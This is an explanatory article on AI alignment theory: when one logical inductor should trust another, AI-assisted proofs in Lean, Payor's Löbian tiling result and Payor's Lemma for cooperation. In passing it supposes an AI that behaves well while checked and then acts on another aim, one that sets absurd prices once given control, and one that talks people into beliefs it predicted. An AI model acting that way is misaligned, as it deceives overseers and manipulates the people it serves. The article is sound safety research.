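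This seems a sensible exchange. The 2025 theorems of Demski and colleagues concern a single agent with a single prior, and their hardest assumptions are about how that agent's choices fit together. They barely cover a successor that started from different beliefs and has computed for longer. But the new model brings back an old defect, because an updateful agent facing counterfactual mugging would still want to rewrite itself.

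Demski thinks a proposed safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. Researchers can't prove absolute safety without assumptions, but they can state their assumptions and connect them rigorously to a conclusion. Demski is willing to start with unrealistic simplifications and remove them later, and hopes the work will eventually produce advice for engineers who build language models.

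### Science as a market

A logical inductor suits this purpose because its traders behave somewhat like competing theories. One trader can bet only on floods and another only on ethics. Unlike the hypotheses in a standard Bayesian model, traders need not be mutually exclusive. They gain influence over the prices when they bet well and lose it when they bet badly.

The AI's market works the same way but may go through thousands of trading days in one human day. Its later prices can represent the judgements of later, improved systems, so Demski also sees the set-up as a partial model of when repeated self-improvement goes well.

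The comparison with science is inexact in places. A new theory often gains credit by explaining old evidence, as general relativity did in 1915 when it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. A trader in a logical inductor earns money only from bets it makes after it enters the market, so it gets no credit for explaining earlier evidence.

### Carrying total trust over

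Demski's approach is to translate the results of Dorst and colleagues on total trust into the setting of logical induction. In the original condition, the predecessor's expectation, conditional on the expert's estimate being at least t, is also at least t. Demski's written account of the translation is an incomplete draft, but the self-trust theorem already shows what form the translation can take.

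Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a sequence of sentences that a program can list efficiently, one for each day. Write Eₙ for the human inductor's expectation on day n, and Aₘ(φₙ) for the price the AI's market will give φₙ on its own day m. The human inductor trusts the AI about these sentences at thresholds pₙ if

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(Aₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ₙ pₙ · Eₙ[Ind(Aₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)].

The other symbols mean the same as in the self-trust theorem. The only change is that the later price belongs to a different market.

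A conditional expectation would divide the left side by the expectation on the right. Multiplying instead avoids dividing by a number that may be close to zero, where a tiny pricing error could completely change the answer. To cover decisions as well as forecasts, we can replace 1(φₙ) with any quantity between 0 and 1 that a program can specify, such as a rescaled utility of opening the dam's gates. Under a matching inequality for low prices, the human estimate should be at most about pₙ when the AI's price is below pₙ.

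### What it means for one process to be more accurate

Dorst and colleagues also showed that total trust in an expert is equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as oneself under every reasonable scoring method. It isn't obvious how to make this comparison for two computable processes. If the axioms prove or refute a sentence, both inductors eventually price it correctly, so their final accuracy is the same. The comparison therefore has to use a stream of new questions and score each price on the day someone needs it.

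A forecast can be scored by the bets it would lead someone to make. Suppose a shop sells tickets that pay $1 if φ is true, at every price from 0 to $1, and a forecaster with probability q buys each ticket that costs less than q. If φ is true, the forecaster misses the gain on every ticket that costs more than q. Summed over all prices, the missed gain is

∫ (1 − t) dt from q to 1 = (1 − q)²/2.

If φ is false, the forecaster loses the price of every ticket it bought, for a total of q²/2. Both totals are half the squared error. Squared error therefore weights all ticket prices equally, while other reasonable scoring methods weight some more than others.

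This helps with inductors because the human market can value each ticket. The trust inequality for high prices means that letting the AI decide whether to buy a ticket looks at least as good as never buying it, and the inequality for low prices means that it looks at least as good as always buying it. If both hold at every ticket price, the human inductor expects the AI's forecast to score at least as well as its own current one under any weighting, apart from errors that vanish in the limit.

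The criterion describes what the human inductor expects of the AI, and this expectation can be wrong. The human inductor may fail to trust an AI that is far more accurate than itself, or trust one that is far less accurate. A theorem about the criterion has to show that the expectation has some basis.

### Why self-trust does not extend to another inductor

The self-trust theorem depends on a trader's ability to sell at the later price. In the earlier example, the trader kept 5 cents whatever happened, because it could sell φ for at least 80 cents whenever it owed 80 cents.

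Now let the later price be the AI's. If the AI prices φ above 80 cents, the trader owes 80 cents and holds a share that the AI's market would buy for that amount. But the trader can sell only in the human market. That market gives a probability of 0.25 to the AI's price exceeding 80 cents and 0.15 to this happening and φ being true, so the share might fetch only 0.15/0.25 = 60 cents. The trader then loses 15 cents overall. This happens a quarter of the time, and the trader gains 5 cents otherwise, so its expected profit is

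0.25 × (−15) + 0.75 × 5 = 0.

The human inductor can therefore doubt the AI without offering anyone a guaranteed profit. If the doubt is mistaken, something other than this argument has to correct it.

### A case where trust follows from a track record

Demski and Berns used their criterion to examine specific proposed setups in which the AI would deserve trust. Demski concentrated on positive results and Berns on negative ones. The theory Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 already settles some simple cases of both kinds. The arguments below follow from that theory, not from the new project's findings.

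Suppose the AI announces a price for each question before the human market opens, and everyone learns the answer before the next question arrives. On days when the AI's price is above 80 cents, φ turns out to be true 85 percent of the time, but the human market's price is only 60 cents. A trader can buy φ only on those days and gain an average of 25 cents a share. Because the answers come promptly, the trader collects its winnings before it bets again, so it never risks more than it has. No trader can keep profiting this way forever against a logical inductor, so the human market's average price on those days must approach 85 cents.

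The human inductor should also respond this way to the AI's announcements if the AI is itself a logical inductor that learns the same answers. If φ were true only 70 percent of the time when the AI priced it above 80 cents, a trader in the AI's market could profit by selling φ on those days. So in the long run, φ must be true at least about 80 percent of the time when the AI prices it above 80 cents. The AI's forecasts become reliable on average, and the human inductor comes to rely on them.

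The argument applies separately to any recurring kind of day that the human market can recognise and for which answers keep arriving, such as stormy nights. It guarantees nothing about a single night, because changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days still leaves a logical inductor. An AI that meets the definition could set sensible prices for a million days and absurd ones on the day people give it control of the dam.

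### A case where both inductors are sound and trust fails

Many questions that matter for alignment never receive a definite answer. Suppose that neither the axioms nor any observation settles the sentence "draining this wetland would be wrong". Two logical inductors with the same axioms and evidence can still converge to different probabilities for it if they gave their traders different amounts of money at the start. The human inductor might settle near 0.7 and the AI near 0.3.

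If the human inductor learns that the AI's price is below 0.35, trust requires it to lower its own price to about 0.35 or less. But it already expected the AI's price to be that low, so its own stays at 0.7. Suppose the AI can choose between an option worth 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise, and an option worth 0.5 for certain. The AI takes the certain 0.5, while the human inductor values the other option at 0.7. The human inductor therefore expects to do 0.2 worse by delegating than by taking the other option itself. More computation won't change this, because both inductors have already converged.

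This can't happen between an inductor and its own later self, because both belong to one sequence of prices with one limit. A constructive proposal therefore has to add some connection between people and AI systems on questions that lack feedback, even if both are good reasoners in the sense that logical induction defines.

One possible connection is to have the AI forecast the human inductor's own later opinion. The wetland question may have no proof, but "what price will the human market give φ a year from now?" has an answer that anyone can check in a year. Let w be Ind applied to the AI's forecast, so that w is close to 1 when the forecast is above p, and let Hₘ(φ) be the later human price. If the human inductor trusts the AI about that price, then Eₙ[Hₘ(φ) · w] is at least about p · Eₙ[w]. An extension of the rule of no expected net update lets it replace Hₘ(φ) with the truth of φ, as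 long as it will know w by the later day. So

Eₙ[1(φ) · w] ≈ Eₙ[Hₘ(φ) · w] ≳ p · Eₙ[w],

which is the trust condition for φ itself.

The drawback is that the AI can be no wiser about φ than people will become. The condition also doesn't restrict how people reach their later opinion, so if the AI can talk them into believing φ, its forecast may be accurate for that reason alone.

### Research by conversation with AI

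Demski calls the working method "vibe research", after vibe coding, in which people have an AI write software and seldom read the code. Most of the work used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with OpenAI's GPT 5.5 occasionally giving a second opinion. Demski and Berns talked once a week and exchanged their raw AI conversations, so that each could ask an AI to summarise whatever interested them in the other's work. Demski wasn't confident that this was faster than ordinary research. It shifted attention from mathematical details to intuitions, but Claude 4.8 had become good enough that it seemed possible to keep making progress.

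Demski asked Claude to verify everything in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) say the language suits AI-assisted mathematics because a small trusted core, the *kernel*, checks proofs from untrusted sources. A set of slides also called *Lean* gives the example of proving that 3 is odd, which requires a number k such that 3 = 2k + 1. The kernel accepts k = 1 and rejects k = 2, regardless of who or what suggested them. A reader can therefore trust a proof that passes without trusting Claude's reasoning.

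A passing proof shows that the formal conclusion follows from the formal assumptions, but not that the formal statement matches the English one. Suppose someone mistakenly defines "the AI's price is high" as "the AI's price is above 1". The price never exceeds 1, so Ind is always zero and the trust condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. Lean would then correctly accept a proof that the human inductor trusts every AI, including one that always gives the wrong answer. An extra assumption can cause a similar problem if it includes most of the conclusion without anyone noticing.

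Several times, Demski found big gaps between what the English and the equations claimed and what Lean had verified, and expected that more remained. When the project became public, Demski had not been reading the Lean proofs or even the formal theorem statements. Instead, Demski asked AI systems whether the statements matched the claims, and studied the arguments as in an ordinary mathematics paper. The formal theorems that passed Lean are proved, but mainly AI systems have checked whether they match the English claims, and their relevance to real AI systems is so far only an assertion.

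No proof checker can help with that last step. Demski wants to know whether the Lean statements match the written explanations, whether the explanations match the intuitions behind them, and whether the intuitions match reality. When an economist published an elaborate mathematical model, it used to be some evidence that they had thought hard about the subject. Demski thinks such models have lost much of their value as evidence now that AI can produce them on request, and that researchers can more easily fool themselves. *The Math and the Territory* proposes "live-discernment", in which people judge the relevance of each AI-made piece of mathematics as they apply it. The proposal draws on how courts developed rules for using video evidence.

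Demski has taken the slower approach of rewriting the results by hand to check that they are understood, and thought a rough draft would take at least a couple more weeks. In the meantime, Demski posted the conversations, AI summaries and meeting recordings so that others could continue the work, warning that the material probably contained some worthless AI output. No finished paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though MATS has advertised the question of when one inductor should trust another as a topic for its fellows.

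### Four things the model leaves out

Demski describes the set-up as "decision-theoretically naive" because its agents *two-box*, meaning they take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. This is hard to avoid in the theory of total trust, which gives each option a fixed value in each possible world, because a world includes what the predictor has already put in the closed box. If the other box holds $1,000, taking both is worth $1,000 more in every world. An AI that takes only the closed box therefore appears to give up $1,000 and fails the test of trust, even if agents like it regularly leave with more money.

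The model also deliberately leaves out updatelessness. This matters least when people mainly need to know whether an AI's beliefs are reliable. It matters more in bargaining, where others may respond to what an agent would do in situations that never arise.

Self-fulfilling prophecies seem a more immediate problem, because people act on forecasts. Suppose an AI publishes the probability of a water shortage in a town. If it announces that a shortage is likely, households fill all their tanks, and a shortage follows 99 percent of the time. If it announces that a shortage is unlikely, households carry on as usual, and one follows 10 percent of the time. The AI is perfectly calibrated whether it announces 99 percent or 10 percent, and a listener who knows the pattern can totally trust it in either case.

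A test of accuracy even favours the wrong AI. The expected squared error is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the AI that causes shortages and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the other. Total trust compares an expert's forecast with what then happens and has no term for what would have happened after a different forecast. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) calls this difficulty *performative prediction* and discusses it as an objection to its own argument that an honest predictor would be safe. The problem is worse when the AI forecasts human opinion, as in the wetland example, since people may adopt a view partly because the AI predicted that they would.

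Finally, Demski describes the approach as an *outer alignment* scheme only. It addresses whether a system would behave well if it achieved the objective its designers trained it on, not whether training produces a system with that objective, which is the problem of *inner alignment*. A theorem about two inductors assumes the AI is an inductor of the stated kind, but a real training process might produce a system that forecasts well while people are checking and has some other aim. Something similar could happen inside the AI's market. A trader could bet well for years, grow rich, and then spend its fortune pushing one price the wrong way on the night of a flood. It would lose its money only after the gates had moved.

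## What a proof-based approach can still do

The simplest proof-based agents cannot accept exact copies of themselves as successors. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor presents a small change that lets them. The predecessor still needs a proof before it accepts a successor, but it no longer has to prove outright that the successor's whole future is safe.

### The chocolate problem

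Payor took the setting from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), a post by the LessWrong user cousin_it. Someone either offers a program X some chocolate or shows it the source code of a program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X should accept the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors that begins with X. Accepting chocolate represents the safe behaviour the designers want to preserve.

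If X refused all successors, it could never improve. It could accept only programs with exactly its own source code, but it would then reject a copy with one comment reworded. A more flexible X would accept Y if the formal system *T* proves that Y and all its later successors accept chocolate. This version of X rejects itself because of Löb's theorem.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, warned that reasoning about successors can be too weak to approve obviously good changes or so strong that it approves obviously bad ones. One possible repair to the flexible program makes it too strong. Under this repair, X accepts Y if *T* proves "if X is safe, then Y is safe". Suppose Y refuses chocolate. If X accepted Y, X would be unsafe, so the conditional would be true because its first half was false. *T* can formalize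 this argument, so it proves that if the conditional is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, *T* then proves the conditional, and X accepts Y.

The 2017 post also gives a version that works. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, and in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate. X accepts Y if *T* proves that, for every n, Y can't lose within n steps unless X can. X accepts itself and every program that *T* proves safe.

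### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor's solution changes the definition of a safe program. Call X *good₁* if every program in every finite chain of accepted successors starting from X accepts chocolate. Equivalently, X accepts chocolate and accepts only good₁ successors. Bot₁ accepts chocolate, and it accepts a program Y exactly when *T* proves that Y is good₁, written □good₁(Y). Bot₁ therefore accepts itself only if *T* proves good₁(Bot₁).

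1. Bot₁ always accepts chocolate, so good₁(Bot₁) amounts to the claim that □good₁(Y) → good₁(Y) for every Y.
2. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. Then good₁(Y) is equivalent to a contradiction, ⊥, and the claim includes □⊥ → ⊥.
3. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves □⊥ → ⊥ only if it proves ⊥. A consistent *T* therefore cannot prove good₁(Bot₁).

Now call X *good₂* if it accepts chocolate and accepts a program Y only if □good₂(Y) holds. Bot₂ accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y exactly when □good₂(Y) holds.

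4. good₂(Bot₂) amounts to the claim that □good₂(Y) → □good₂(Y) for every Y.
5. Every statement implies itself, so *T* proves good₂(Bot₂), and Bot₂ accepts itself.

Bot₁ must prove in advance that all its successors will be safe, while Bot₂ must prove only that whenever it accepts a successor, a proof of that successor's safety will exist. Payor credits a commenter called Giles with having had the same idea 13 years earlier.

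The definition of good₂ refers to itself, but only inside □, where *T* can handle self-reference. One reader worried that many different properties might fit the definition, in which case programs using different ones would reject each other. The reader later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that *T* can prove all such properties equivalent.

Payor uses Löb's theorem to sketch a proof that □good₁(X) implies □good₂(X). Bot₂ therefore accepts every program that Bot₁ would, and it accepts Bot₁ too.

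### The assumption that *T* is sound

Suppose Bot₂ accepts Y, and Y accepts Z. Because Bot₂ is good₂, *T* proves that Y is good₂. If *T* is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, then Y is good₂, so *T* also proves that Z is good₂, and Z accepts chocolate. Each further link needs the same step from "*T* proves it" to "it is true", as does the 2017 solution. Payor can assume from outside that *T* is sound, but Bot₂ cannot prove it.

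Consistency of *T* is not enough. Suppose we add to ordinary arithmetic the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the new system is still consistent. But it proves that a contradiction is provable, and therefore that every statement is provable, including "Z is good₂" for every program Z. Now let Y accept chocolate and accept every program as its successor. The system proves that Y is good₂, so Bot₂ accepts Y, and Y can then accept a program that refuses chocolate, which breaks the chain after two handovers.

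Bot₂ avoids the part of the Löbian obstacle that stopped an agent from approving a copy of itself. Each generation can use the same *T*, so the proof systems don't get weaker, and Bot₂ doesn't need to predict which programs its successor will accept. An agent that needs to trust *T*'s proofs in general still faces the obstacle.

Payor's own example of this is a bot that accepts Y if *T* proves that a proof of good₂(Y) exists. If *T* is sound, such a proof exists, so this bot accepts the same programs as Bot₂. Yet Bot₂ rejects this bot, because to accept it, *T* would have to prove □□good₂(Y) → □good₂(Y) for every Y. When Y refuses chocolate, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥, and by Löb's theorem *T* would then prove □⊥, the statement that *T* is inconsistent, which a sound system never proves.

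Payor calls the method brittle because it works only when the successor is about to run another proof search of the same kind. Payor suspects that the trouble comes from using one proof to guarantee the soundness of proofs of every length. For any fixed length k, *T* can prove that if φ has a proof no longer than k, then φ is true, because *T* can check all the candidate proofs. Löb's theorem applies only when there is no limit on the length. Payor would like a theory of proof that tracks such limits. On a personal website, Payor reports working on models of proof in which Löb's theorem doesn't hold.

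### Demski's case for expected value

In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski said that proof-based licensing had lost its appeal because probabilistic results seemed likely to be strong enough and to need "much less suspicious-looking solutions". Bot₂ is an example of a solution that looks suspicious, because its self-acceptance rests on a statement that implies itself. Payor also considers whether the change is a hack.

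Demski also thinks that maximising expected value describes agents better than searching for proofs. Almost any action at a real dam carries some chance of a flood, so an agent that acts only when it can rule floods out will rarely act. Demski would therefore prefer to prove safety properties of a system as a whole, show that they tile under reasonable assumptions, and check what happens when the assumptions fail slightly. AI safety would still involve plenty of proof, but researchers would do the proving when they design the agent, instead of the agent proving a safety condition for every action. Payor's result partly meets the objection to proving safety action by action, since good₂ describes a whole program and its successors.

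The best argument for proof is that it removes the risk that builds up over many rewrites. A reader asked Payor whether a small chance of failure would be acceptable if it shrank fast enough with each generation. For example, if the first handover has a one in 1,000 chance of failure and the chance halves with each later one, the total stays below two in 1,000 however long the chain is. Payor agreed that a realistic system might need probabilities, but asked what reason we would have to trust them on the questions that matter for safety. Logical induction is the best answer Payor knows of, but its guarantees allow it to assign absurd probabilities any finite number of times.

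This matters because the theorems about trust concern what the predecessor expects, and a high expectation can be wrong. If the gauge were much less reliable than the dam program believed, the program would hand over the gates when keeping them closed would have been better.

A proof has a similar weakness if its axioms describe the outside world. An agent whose axioms include "the gauge is always right" could prove that its successor will never cause a flood. Proof is more useful for facts about the program itself, such as whether a new planning routine can ever send the command to open all the gates at once. The answer depends on the code, so the proof needs only the axioms of arithmetic and a description of the computer. Demski's case therefore seems convincing for decisions that depend on weather or people, but much weaker for fixed rules about what a program may do.

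Opinions were already mixed in 2016, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published reviewers' comments on MIRI's research. The comments include doubts that the Löbian obstacle is important, but also a defence of mathematical proof as "powerful machinery" whose role in reasoning nobody fully understands.

### Payor's Lemma and cooperation

Demski still expects reasoning of this general kind to matter when several agents have to cooperate. Suppose three dams on one river are run by different programs that can read one another's code. Holding back some water leaves a program slightly worse off, but all three do better if they all hold back than if none does. If each program tries to simulate the others before it decides, none ever finishes.

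Programs can avoid this regress by proving things about one another. In the older method, each program cooperates if it can prove that the others will. This guarantees that they all cooperate if *T* proves they do, and from that guarantee Löb's theorem gives a proof that they all cooperate. Payor dislikes this as a model of choice, because the programs don't see that they could all cooperate and then choose to.

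Payor's alternative uses a lemma that Andrew Critch published in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). Let x be "all three programs cooperate". *Payor's Lemma* is:

If *T* proves □(□x → x) → x, then *T* proves x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) reads □x → x as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does cooperate. Under this reading, the lemma's hypothesis is that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. *T* proves each line of the following argument.

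1. x → (□x → x), since a conditional is true whenever its second half is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because with line 1, any proof of x can be extended to a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by hypothesis.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because *T* has just proved line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this argument needs no self-referential sentence and never uses the step from □x to □□x.

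To use the lemma, each dam program cooperates exactly when it can prove □x → x. If all three follow this rule, the hypothesis holds and they all cooperate. In Critch's full theorem, the programs may use different proof systems, and □x means that every system proves x. A program that always defects cannot exploit the others, because its defection makes x false, and □x → x would then mean that no proof of x exists. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent *T* can't prove that, so the other two defect as well.

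The lemma works equally well if x is harmful. If x is "all three dams open every gate", programs that follow the same rule will prove that they open the gates, then open them and flood the valley. A commenter on Demski's *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025) made the general point that bringing about a bad outcome because you believe it will happen is fatalism. The agents therefore need some other reason to apply the rule only to outcomes they want.

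### A version for probabilities

In *Comparing Payor and Loeb*, Demski explains that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile. Two agents may fail to cooperate because one uses standard arithmetic and the other adds an axiom that standard arithmetic is sound, even if each would assign a high probability to both systems being sound. Real agents are uncertain about whether such systems are sound, so a useful theory of cooperation has to work with probabilities.

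Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) replaces □x with B(x), which means the agent assigns x a probability above a fixed number c. In ordinary reasoning, confidence drops at each step. For example, if c is 0.9 and an agent believes both a and "a implies b" with a probability above 0.9, its probability for b is only guaranteed to be above 0.8. Payor's proof avoids this loss because line 2 uses an implication that *T* has proved. If *T* proves that a implies b, b is at least as probable as a, so B(a) implies B(b) with the same c. The remaining steps work as before.

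Demski did not show that the rules this proof needs are consistent for an agent that reasons about its own probabilities. In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) tried to show this using the theory of Christiano and colleagues, treating "has probability 1" as equivalent to "*T* proves it". Demski objected that the two are different. In that theory, the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 1" gets probability 1, although it is false and *T* can't prove it. Kumar later called the post's framing somewhat confused but stood by some of its intuitions. In 2026, LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* entry still described the probabilistic version as something that might work out.

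One reader of Kumar's post considered agents that only probably cooperate when their conditions are met. *T* then proves only that the group's cooperation is likely by the agents' own estimates. Demski noted that this guarantee is looser because it depends on how good those estimates are. Demski also doesn't yet know how to turn the lemma into a general way of making decisions, since Critch's agents need someone to tell them in advance what counts as cooperating.

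### Guarantees and assumptions

If *T* is sound, Bot₂ begins a chain of successors that always accept chocolate, however long the chain gets. For this to be useful, designers must be able to state the behaviour they want as a formal rule, and the agent must be able to find the proofs. The 2017 post gives its programs an oracle that answers every question about provability, which no computer can do.

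An agent that relies on total trust can pursue goals that nobody can reduce to such a rule, like avoiding floods while generating power. But the theory guarantees only that delegating looks at least as good as not delegating by the agent's own probabilities, and only if the successor shares the agent's utilities.

Small errors in probabilities often do no harm. With a gauge that is right nine times in ten, handing over the gates beats leaving them open or closed whenever the true chance of a storm is between 10 and 90 percent, so the program's estimate of 30 percent could be far off without leading to a worse choice. Accuracy matters more when the stakes are high. If a flood scores −200, handing over is best only when the chance of a storm is between about 0.3 and 21 percent. A program that estimated 20 percent when the true figure was 30 would hand over the gates and score 2.4 lower on average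 than if it had opened them.

A design could use both approaches. In the repair crew example, locking the drain valves made it worthwhile to delegate to a successor that liked drained reservoirs. A proof that the successor's code never sends the drain command would serve the same purpose as the lock. If "never sends that command" replaces accepting chocolate in Payor's method, the method could extend the restriction to later successors, and the predecessor could use expected value to decide whether to let them choose the gate.
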